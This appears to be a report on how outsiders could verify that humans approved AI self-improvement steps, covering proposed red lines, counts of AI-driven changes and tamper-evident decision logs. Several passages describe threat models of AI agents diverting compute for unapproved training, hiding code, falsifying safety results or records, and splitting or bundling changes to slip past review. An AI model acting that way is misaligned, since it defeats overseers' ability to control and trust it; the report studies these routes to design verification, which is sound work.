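# Verifying that human approval of AI self-improvement steps actually occurred

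## What would a verifier have to establish?

Verifying human approval means confirming, from outside an AI company, that people authorized the changes that AI systems made to themselves or to their successors. This has become a practical problem because scientists and politicians have proposed international rules that would allow such changes only with explicit human approval. Such rules would have little force if nobody outside the company could tell whether anyone had approved.

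A *self-improvement step* is a change to an AI system, to its successor or to the process that trains them, which an AI system proposed, designed or carried out. *Approval* is an authorized person's decision to let a given step go ahead. The *developer* is the company or state body that builds the AI system, and the *verifier* is the regulator, auditor or foreign state that checks the developer's claims.

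### The red line

In Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI development. The first item in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it covers a model that trains a better successor as well as one that alters itself.

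About two dozen people signed, according to the list on the dialogues' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Russell and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. The AI companies on the list are Chinese. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. No Beijing signatory is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the signatures do not bind any company or state. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

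Read literally, the Beijing wording concerns ability. A system that *could* improve itself unaided would breach it even if it never did so, and checking for that ability takes capability tests. A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) restated the rule in terms of what developers allow, and its summary extended the rule to the improvement of other AI systems. In that form the rule concerns events, which leave evidence. "Assistance" seems to mean that people must take some part in the work as well as permit it, but the Beijing statement defines neither "assistance" nor "approval".

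Clymer and colleagues, writing after a two-day workshop of 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policy, concede that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". They do not supply the criteria, but they offer four safeguards, in two pairs.

The first pair should be in place by the time AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) automate most of a developer's research and engineering. The paper's test for that point is whether giving up the agents would reduce the developer's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even though agents do much of the work. They should also have tools to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting a training run without authorization.

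The second pair has a later deadline, the point at which agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. By then, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and should secure their software against theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves. All four recommendations are the considered opinion of a workshop and have no experimental support. They are still useful here because a verifier would want to confirm, among other things, that approvers understand what they approve and that unapproved steps are caught.

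### How developers build and change a model

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. In *pre-training*, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights after each error. This gives the model wide knowledge but no settled purpose, so *post-training* directs it towards one. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and then often has it attempt tasks while a separate program, the *reward function*, scores each attempt. This training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, so a careless reward function trains the wrong behaviour. If it gives marks for passing a test, for example, the model may learn to tamper with the test.

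A *training run* is one continuous process of using many chips to adjust a model's weights on data. During a run, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training. A new run can start from any checkpoint, so a model's history branches somewhat like a family tree. The developer has released some branches and abandoned others, and may have lost track of some.

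The model runs inside ordinary software, which includes standing instructions, tools for running code or searching files, a memory, permissions, and other models that check the output. An engineer or an AI agent can rewrite this software in minutes and make the whole system more capable without changing the model's weights. A self-improvement step may therefore be a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, or a ten-line edit to a tool. The run is visible in electricity use and chip schedules, while the edit is recorded, if anywhere, in the history of a code repository. AI agents already do a good part of both kinds of work at the leading developers.

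### Five claims

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new reward function for the successor model on Monday, a named manager signs the proposal on Tuesday, and the run starts on Wednesday. The developer shows a verifier the proposal, the signature and the launch record, and considers them sufficient proof of human approval.

For the red line to hold, the verifier needs more than those three documents. It has to establish five things: the approver was authorized, the approval came before the change, it was for this exact change, the approver examined the change before approving it, and every other such change was approved in the same way. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true.

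**Authority.** The manager was on leave, and a colleague with the same expertise read the proposal and signed in her place. The colleague would have stopped the run over a fault, and the team would have obeyed. Only the right to decide was missing, because the developer's rules gave that decision to the manager alone. This can look like a technicality. But if any competent signature will do, a team under pressure can go looking for a willing signer. (In a worse variant the agent signs with the manager's password, and then no human examined anything either.)

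A verifier would have to establish that approval came before the run. Suppose the run began on Monday night and the manager reviewed the proposal on Tuesday. She studied it properly, ready to halt the run, found nothing wrong and signed, but somebody dated the entry Monday. For one night, the model trained on a reward function that no human had accepted. If she had refused, someone would have had to find and delete every checkpoint from that night.

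**Match.** A verifier would have to establish that the version approved was the version that ran. The manager approved one version of the reward function, but that evening the agent rewrote two lines while fixing an error that would have crashed the run. Wednesday's run used the rewritten file. Even if nobody meant any harm, one misplaced minus sign in a reward function can reward the worst answers and punish the best.

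**Completeness.** The verifier would have to establish that no unapproved run took place. Suppose everything about the reward function was in order, but in the same week the agent used chips set aside for small experiments to train a different copy of the model without asking anyone. The file on the approved run would contain no trace of the other one. Clymer and colleagues' threat models include agents diverting computing power meant for experiments, or compromising the developer's servers so subtly that its staff do not know what code is running. They compare the second case to Stuxnet, the malware that concealed its code from Iranian scientists. A developer in that position would sincerely but wrongly assure the verifier that no unapproved run had taken place.

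A verifier would have to establish that the approval was *substantive*, meaning that the approver examined the step, could have refused it, and had the time and skill to judge it. Approval is *nominal* if it exists on record but rested on no real examination of the step. For example, a manager with sixty requests in her queue might open one for twenty seconds and sign it, leaving accurate records of a nominal approval. A manager may also be unable to refuse in practice, for example because her superiors have already announced the launch date.

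Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with goals of their own might falsify the results of safety experiments. They advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A manager could spend a whole day skillfully reviewing a falsified test report and still not understand the step being approved. A verifier therefore has to consider whether the approver was given accurate material, as well as whether the approver was diligent.

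The five claims require very different evidence. Good records of a single run could in principle establish who signed, when, and for which file. To show that no step went unapproved, a verifier needs some view of the developer's code and all of its computing. Whether the manager examined what she signed depends partly on what she was thinking, so records give only indirect evidence, such as how long the file was open or what questions she asked.

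### Whether a decision was made, and whether it was wise

A verifier who has established all five claims knows that a competent person looked at the change and agreed to it, but not whether that decision was wise. Likewise, finding that a developer broke the rule does not show that the change was harmful.

The Beijing signatories also put the onus on developers to demonstrate that no system will cross the red lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Current science is far from being able to provide this. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It said there is "no reliable evidence" that they are adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the Reuters report in The Straits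 Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A verifier who insisted on proof that a new reward function was safe would, at present, have to reject nearly everything or take someone's word.

Proving only that a decision took place is a more modest demand. It also has a political advantage, because two governments can agree that a signature preceded a run even if they disagree completely about how dangerous the run was. Such a rule would still permit a reckless run if the approval was documented. Approval adds a named person who had the chance to say no, and whether that is enough depends on the other rules around it.

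Checking that a human reviewed a step can't be fully separated from judging the step itself. To tell whether the manager really examined the reward function, the verifier must have some idea of what a careful reader would have noticed in it, and that takes technical judgment.

### Who is checking

The evidence a verifier needs depends largely on who the verifier is. A regulator with legal powers can demand records, question employees, enter premises and punish false statements. Because lying to it is risky, even ordinary company records are some evidence. A foreign state has no such powers over the developer. It sees only what the developer or its government agrees to show and what it can observe from a distance, and it must consider that the government may be helping the developer hide something. Inspection between states therefore needs its own methods.

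IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its September 2024 meeting in Venice, outlines a way to divide the work between domestic authorities and an international body. Developers would demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines set at the previous IDAIS meeting, in Beijing. The international body could, over time, commit to verification methods for enforcing those domestic regimes. A foreign state would then mostly be checking another country's regulator. It would not have to read a rival's training code, but it would have to trust that the regulator is competent and honest.

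A verifier without legal powers can quickly reach the limit of what a company will disclose, as an episode from December 2026 shows. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had received internal data from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's report came out with redactions, and a committee of the British House of Commons asked on what basis. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White also wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A rival state could hardly expect more disclosure than a cooperative company gave the parliament of a friendly country.

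### Where the politics stands

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The prime minister was responding to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails for the agreement:

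- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the target is the leaders' summit in November 2027, though Burnham conceded that safeguards may have to start sooner. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

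None of the four guardrails, as published, requires anyone to approve a self-improvement step in advance. Being able to "step in" means being able to intervene once something has gone wrong, and a developer could provide that through good monitoring and an off switch without asking anyone's permission. The guardrail on independent experts is more promising for verification, since it would at least give an outsider access. Much will depend on the institute's standards.

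The British plan also needs the support of Washington and Beijing (Chatham House, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Within about a week, however, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Meanwhile, the scientists' own dialogues have turned to more immediate dangers. The declaration from their 2026 London meeting focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and treats loss of control as one of the challenges further ahead (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*,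 2026).

Proposals in the US Congress would give a verifier different things to check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But a self-improvement step happens inside the company, perhaps months before release, and may involve a model that is never released. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Under a ban, signatures would be irrelevant and the verifier would have to establish only whether any self-improvement step had taken place, which is purely a completeness problem.

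Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. White told the Commons committee that these include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep humans in the loop. A speed limit is no substitute for approval, but it could give approvers more time to read what they are approving.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement or US federal statute requires a developer to obtain human approval for a self-improvement step, and Business Quarter found no timetable for a dedicated British AI law. The European Union, China and individual US states have their own AI rules, which may be relevant to parts of the problem. Until an outside rule specifies who may approve a step, the claim about authority depends on the developer's own policy. An "authorized person" is whoever that policy names, and the developer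 can change it at any time.

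## How many AI-driven changes are there to approve?

A leading developer might have more changes to approve on a normal day than the sixty in the imaginary manager's queue. None of the big companies seems to publish a count of the changes that AI systems make to its models. They publish related figures, such as the share of code that AI writes or the hours that agents work, and each company decides what to count. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Any estimate of how much work an approval rule would create has to start from those releases.

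### What the companies report

Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites two figures from Anthropic's June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*: AI models create 80% of the company's code, and the typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. The Decoder's article on the same paper, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share in its title.

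The gap may exist because the two percentages measure different things. Engineers *merge* a change when they accept it into the company's shared code, and they discard some of what they and their agents write. AI's share of merged code can therefore differ from its share of all code written, and Goldstein does not specify which one the 80% refers to. An approval rule would mostly apply to merged code, since a discarded draft changes nothing, although an agent can also run unmerged code in an experiment. Neither percentage separates code that trains a model from unrelated code, such as code for the billing system.

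*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower share for Google, citing a figure of 50% of new code from its parent company, Alphabet. More code doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. White told the Commons committee that METR had found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate, far less than eight times, even allowing for different baselines.

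Anthropic also tries to measure how much of the research AI directs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers AI's share of research and development, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry about AI's share as a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that leads. An AI that leads makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

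De Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, drew on company data like this in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026). According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's account of the letter, AI models led 26% of Anthropic's research and development while people only supervised, up from under 1% in February.

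OpenAI counts every eight hours that an agent runs as one agent workday and compares the total with its researchers' workdays. In mid-August 2026, its research department had 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data. Until June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the humans'. According to ai-monitor's account of the institute's letter, there were nearly six agent workdays per researcher workday, up from half a day early in the year.

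In mid-August, the median researcher used about $600 of model output a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. An approver's queue would therefore be far longer on some teams than on others.

Agent time also measures effort, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that succeeds in eight. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a November success rate of 46% for agents on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Many of the failures would leave nothing to approve, unless the agent had trained a model before failing.

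People still set the priorities at OpenAI and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems, according to the company's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). If that is right, OpenAI already has something like approval for its largest steps. But the same post announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so one instruction from a person can now lead to several days' worth of smaller decisions.

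### How much of this do people read?

About 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's account of the institute's letter. Monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did), and a person read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The account doesn't include the period over which the 100,000 were flagged, so the daily workload can't be calculated from it.

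Reading a flagged transcript differs from approving a change because the agent has already done the work. Software flagged each transcript because something in it looked suspicious, whether or not the agent had altered a model, and a single transcript may contain twenty changes or none. Anthropic's engineers may well have reviewed thousands of other changes before merging them. Still, the figure gives a sense of proportion, because people read almost none of even the flagged transcripts.

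### What counts as one change?

Suppose an agent notices that a model is bad at reading tables. It writes a 40-line program that generates two million practice examples. The developer tries the examples in twelve short training runs with different settings, keeps the best result, and uses the same data for the next generation of the model. In a decision log, the developer could honestly count this as 40 lines of code, one dataset, twelve training runs, or a small part of one new generation.

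The stages of research complicate the count further. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An agent might propose an idea that a person then codes, and a second agent might run the experiment, and all of that still counts as a self-improvement step. When AI writes 80% or more of the code, the definition covers nearly everything that affects a model, even a corrected typo in a training program.

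Some improvements involve no training and produce no new checkpoint. A developer can rewrite a model's tools, give the model more time to work on each problem, or have several copies check one another's answers.

Companies also have trouble choosing a unit for counting changes. In a November follow-up to its September post, OpenAI lists lines of code changed, research experiments and a score on a capabilities index as separate measures of output. A developer under an approval rule would also have a reason to choose its unit carefully, since it could bundle a hundred changes into one request. An agent could also split a worrying change into many smaller ones that look harmless.

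A law could reduce the number of changes that need approval by exempting routine work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Sorting by configuration would mean judging a change more by the set-up in which it happens, such as what an agent may do alone, than by the size of the edit. An agent that fixes a bug at an engineer's request might then count as routine, while the same agent choosing and launching its own experiments would not.

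A rule could also use Anthropic's distinction between AI collaborating on work and leading it, and require approval only for work that AI leads. That rule would have covered almost none of Anthropic's research in February and about a quarter of it on the latest figure. But with any exemption, the verifier also has to check that exempted changes qualify, because a developer could label a change routine to avoid seeking approval.

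### A worked example

Take a developer whose agents make 10,000 changes a day that fall under the rule. This number is an assumption. It works out at one change a day for every three agents on Anthropic's platform. That may be too low, because an agent can finish several tasks in a day, or too high, because many of those agents may be doing work that never touches a model. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each change and can manage six hours of careful reading a day. Then:

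10,000 changes × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours a day

2,500 hours ÷ 6 hours per reviewer ≈ 417 reviewers

If the agents work through the weekend and the reviewers don't, the developer needs about 580 reviewers. If every change requires two signatures, the number doubles. A large company could afford 417 salaries, but it would also have to find 417 people who can judge a reward function in 15 minutes.

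The table compares this with two narrower rules. All the inputs are assumptions, including 250 working days a year.

| What needs approval | How many | Time on each | Review hours per working day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI-driven change | 10,000 a day | 15 minutes | 2,500 | 417 |
| Training runs only | 50 a day | 4 hours | 200 | 34 |
| New generations only | 4 a year | 1,000 hours | 16 | 3 |

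Reviewing only new generations instead of every change cuts the staff needed by a factor of more than 100, even though each review takes 4,000 times longer. A developer would probably not keep three people reading all year. A team of twelve could instead spend about 14 working days on each new generation.

The time allowed per review matters as much as the unit. At one minute each, 28 people could review all 10,000 changes, but at two hours each the developer would need more than 3,300. A verifier can also use the number of reviewers and approvals to calculate the average review time. If a developer has 50 reviewers and logs 10,000 approvals a day, each change got an average of 1.8 minutes. Some changes take only seconds to check, so this average wouldn't prove that the approvals were nominal, but it would help the verifier decide where to start asking questions before opening any files.

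The load is also growing. OpenAI's agent time per researcher rose almost twelvefold during 2026. If the number of changes rose as fast, the 417 reviewers would have to become nearly 5,000 in less than a year. Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They expect automation to widen the gap in some ways and narrow it in others. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to review, and a company may employ fewer researchers who could review them. But agents also leave detailed logs, AI tools can help with checking, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to read it, if the company lets them use the time that way.

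### What each unit would let a verifier check

If every code change needs approval, the verifier has fairly good evidence to work with. Code repositories record who changed which lines and when, so the verifier can compare the approved version with the merged one line by line. It is harder to establish that the records are complete, because the verifier would need to see every repository and also the small programs that agents write, run once and delete. The verifier would also have to believe that several hundred people really examined 10,000 changes a day. If the verifier were a foreign state, no developer would want to show it the source code.

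If each training run needs approval, the verifier can check chips as well as documents. Anthropic, quoted by Wheatley, calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But improvements made without training would need no approval. The law would probably also need a minimum run size, and a developer could do a lot of useful work in runs just below it. A large run that crashes and restarts from a checkpoint with a corrected setting could count as one run or two. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large run can involve interventions on the fly, so the finished run may differ from the one somebody approved.

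A rule that counted only pre-training would leave out still more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. People would then approve a few measured gains in ability instead of individual changes. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the scored practice that comes in post-training. An AI agent could redesign that whole stage and make the model much better at writing code without changing the pre-training loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool.

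New generations are the easiest unit to count and leave the most time for each review, but companies decide what to call a generation. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November 2026. The numbering suggests an update, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI officially rated "High" for AI self-improvement, according to ai-monitor. A rule requiring approval only for whole-number generations would not have covered it.

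By the time a new generation is ready, agents may have made tens of thousands of changes, and the approver sees only their combined effect. She can refuse the whole model, but she will struggle to identify which change she objects to. It is also unclear when she should give her approval. Before training starts, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. If she waits until training is finished, she can test the model, but the change has already happened, and agents may be using the new model to build the next one.

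## Can a log prove that approval came before the change?

A *decision log* is a developer's record of who approved or refused which step, when, and on what grounds. If the log is an ordinary file, anyone with the right permissions can edit it without leaving a trace. In the example where the run began on Monday night and the manager reviewed it on Tuesday, someone could hide the breach by changing one word. Cryptographers showed in the early 1990s how to make such edits detectable, and their methods take little computation. A log built this way is good evidence of dates and file versions, but much weaker evidence that nothing is missing or that a person made the recorded decisions.

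### Hashing and signing the approval

A *hash* is a short digital fingerprint of a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If the agent misplaces one minus sign in a 400-line reward function, the hash changes, and a verifier can notice that without reading the code.

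The manager's approval then becomes a short entry containing the hash of the reward function, her decision, her reasons and the time. She signs the entry with a *private key*, a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry, but can't use the public key to produce such a signature. If the agent rewrites two lines on Tuesday evening, the file no longer matches the hash she signed.

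The signature shows that somebody used the manager's key. Whether that was the manager, a colleague or an agent depends on how the developer issues and guards its keys. The law on electronic signatures has dealt with this problem for decades.

### Chaining the entries

With the measures described so far, the manager could still sign an entry on Tuesday and date it Monday. To lock the order of entries, the developer puts the hash of each entry into the next one. The table uses a toy three-digit hash, calculated by multiplying the previous entry's hash by 7, adding a number that stands for the new entry's text, and keeping the last three digits.

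| Entry | Text number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00: agent submits reward function | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Monday 22:00: run starts | 630 | 412 × 7 + 630 = 3,514 | 514 |
| Tuesday 11:00: manager approves | 158 | 514 × 7 + 158 = 3,756 | 756 |

At midnight on Monday, the developer sent its latest hash, 514, to an outside auditor. A hash given to another party in advance is called a *commitment*.

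On Wednesday, someone at the developer tries to make the approval appear to come before the run by inserting an approval dated Monday 18:00, with the text number 271. Its hash is 155 (412 × 7 + 271 = 3,155). The hash for the start of the run is now calculated from 155, so it becomes 715 (155 × 7 + 630 = 1,715). The forgery fails because the auditor has 514 for that entry. Editing an existing entry also changes its hash. For example, moving the start of the run to Wednesday might change its text number to 645, which gives a hash of 529.

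Because the text number has only three digits, the forger could keep rewording the false approval until its number came to 528, which leads back to 514. That would take about a thousand tries. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody could finish the search.

Without the commitment, the developer could insert the false approval and recalculate every later hash in moments, and the new chain would still pass verification. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying the chain reveals truncation only if someone other than the developer has a hash from one of the removed entries, because a chain that has lost its last fifty entries is still valid.

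The developer can also alter the log before sending the hash. In the example, the run started at 22:00 and the hash went out at midnight, so an approval fabricated at 23:30 would have passed. Sending a hash every hour would leave the developer at most an hour to make such changes.

### Before and after

A developer that doesn't want to rely on one auditor can use a timestamping service. Haber and Stornetta worried that such a service might collude with a client, so they linked clients' requests together. Each certificate includes data from the previous client's request, and the service tells each client who made the next one. A challenger can then ask the clients before and after for their certificates. To back-date a document, the service would have to invent a chain of clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and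 has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

The usual internet protocol for timestamps, RFC 3161, is simpler and requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs the result. The service must not put the client's identity in the stamp. Because it receives only a hash, a developer could have its approvals stamped without revealing what they concern.

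Clock accuracy matters when agents work fast. Unless the timestamping service guarantees the order of its timestamps, two timestamps show which event came first only if they differ by more than their combined margins of error. If each is accurate to within a minute, an approval and a launch recorded 90 seconds apart could have happened in either order.

A bigger difficulty is that a timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. It can prove that the approval existed by Tuesday at 11:00, but the verifier also needs to know that the run started after that. A stamp on the launch record can't prove this, because the developer can start a run on Monday and have the record stamped on Wednesday.

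*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to show a document was created after a given moment, it has to contain something nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of a hostage holding that day's newspaper works the same way. A developer could apply this to training by deriving the run's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, from the timestamp on the approval. A run that used this seed can't have begun before the approval. The verifier would still need training records to check that the run really used the seed, and the developer might have secretly trained another model on the same file before the approval.

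### Public logs

Web security uses a public version of the chained log. A browser relies on a *certificate* to tell a real website from an impostor's copy, and the companies that issue certificates sometimes give one to the wrong person. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes logs of certificates that anyone can inspect for mistakes. These logs are *append-only*, meaning the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed.

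The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. A developer that logged 10,000 approvals a day would have 3.65 million entries after a year, and a proof for any one of them would need at most 22 hashes. A similarly short proof confirms that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

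Certificate Transparency also addresses missing entries. The plan is for browsers to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would make an unlogged certificate useless to its holder. A self-improvement step doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance in this way. Chips can train a model whether or not the run is logged, unless the developer has installed something that blocks unlogged runs.

The operator of a public log can show different versions of it to different visitors. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Verifiers could catch an operator doing this by regularly comparing the root hashes they have received.

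### Missing entries

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and outside commitments can't show that a log is complete. The proof can be applied to two possible weeks in the running example. In the first, the developer carries out a single run, with approval. In the second, the developer does the same, but an agent also trains a second copy of the model and records nothing. The logs for the two weeks are identical, including their hashes and outside commitments. A verifier who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict on both weeks, but "every run had approval" is false for the second, so the only safe verdict is that the question is undecidable.

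Zhao's assumptions are generous to the developer, which may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. The result holds anyway.

Disproving the claim is much easier, because one unapproved run is enough. The verifier needs reliable evidence of the run and a complete record of approvals in which none covers it. If the record has a gap, perhaps because the developer lost a day's entries while moving its storage, the lost entries may have included the approval. Zhao would report the loss as a separate failure. A regulator could go further and treat every gap as a breach, which would at least remove the incentive to lose entries.

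In an experiment reported in *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own records. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The software's hash chain verified all 28 records because it detects only changes made after an entry is recorded. Gaps also occur without deliberate falsification. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

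Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and had three people read each altered copy. By majority vote, the readers identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

A second record, kept outside the agent's software, did far better. The researchers logged the messages passing between the software and the model, then compared that log with the agent's own record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and all the traffic had to pass through the point where the researchers logged it. An agent with access to other chips could bypass such a point. For training runs, the second record would probably have to come from the data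 centre.

### Approval in advance and approval by software

If the manager signs a whole quarter's approvals on 2 January, every one will precede its run and pass a timestamp check. An approval for "any reward function that passes the standard tests" would have a valid signature and a date before the run, but it would leave the agent to decide what the approval covered.

A verifier can rule out approvals signed before a file exists by requiring each approval to contain the file's hash, which nobody can compute until the file is written. An agent could still get changes approved in bulk. It could write a thousand variants of the reward function, combine their hashes into one root hash and ask for a single signature. It could then train on any of them, and the developer could produce a genuine earlier approval for that variant.

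Zhao defends batch approval, within limits. People who must confirm every action separately may come to trust the machine and click through, while an approval that lists its items precisely can still be checked. That seems sensible for ten related files. But a signature on a thousand variants has the same form, so the log should at least record how many files each signature covers.

The manager could also sign both an approval and a refusal of the same file and submit the hashes of both. The developer could then show the approval if the run goes well, or show the refusal and blame an agent for ignoring it if the run goes badly. To prevent this, the verifier should number the entries and insist on seeing the document behind every one.

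Delegation to software is harder to detect. The manager might give a program access to her key so that routine changes don't have to wait for her. If the program signs every change that passes the tests, its log entries will look exactly like hers. Hundreds of signatures in one minute would reveal the program, but a developer that wanted to hide it could add random delays.

Even Zhao's proofs assume that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Zhao also discusses AIMS, a draft internet specification for managing AI agents' identities, which separates permissions that a signed-in user approves from those an agent obtains for itself. Giving software its own keys would similarly show when approval had been delegated to it, as long as nobody lends the software a human's key. Keeping the human's key on a device that requires a touch for every signature would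 make lending harder, though a signature would prove only that somebody touched the device.

### Who should keep the log?

Who keeps the hashes can be decided separately from who keeps the entries. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so almost anyone can store a year of hourly hashes. The entries may contain code, test results and employees' names.

| Who keeps it | What rewriting an old entry would take | What the custodian can probably read | Main weakness |
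|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Recalculating the chain | Everything | Nobody outside can detect a rewrite |
| Auditor | The auditor's help, or a break-in | What the contract allows | The developer may choose and pay the auditor |
| Regulator | The regulator's help, or a break-in | Whatever the law lets it demand | Foreign states may suspect it of protecting a national company |
| Several states | Help from all of them | Hashes only | They can't make the developer open an entry |

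A log that the developer controls can still reveal clumsy tampering, such as edits by an employee who can't recalculate the whole chain. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The paper proposes anchoring the hashes of critical records, such as requests for human approval, outside the organization while keeping the sensitive contents inside.

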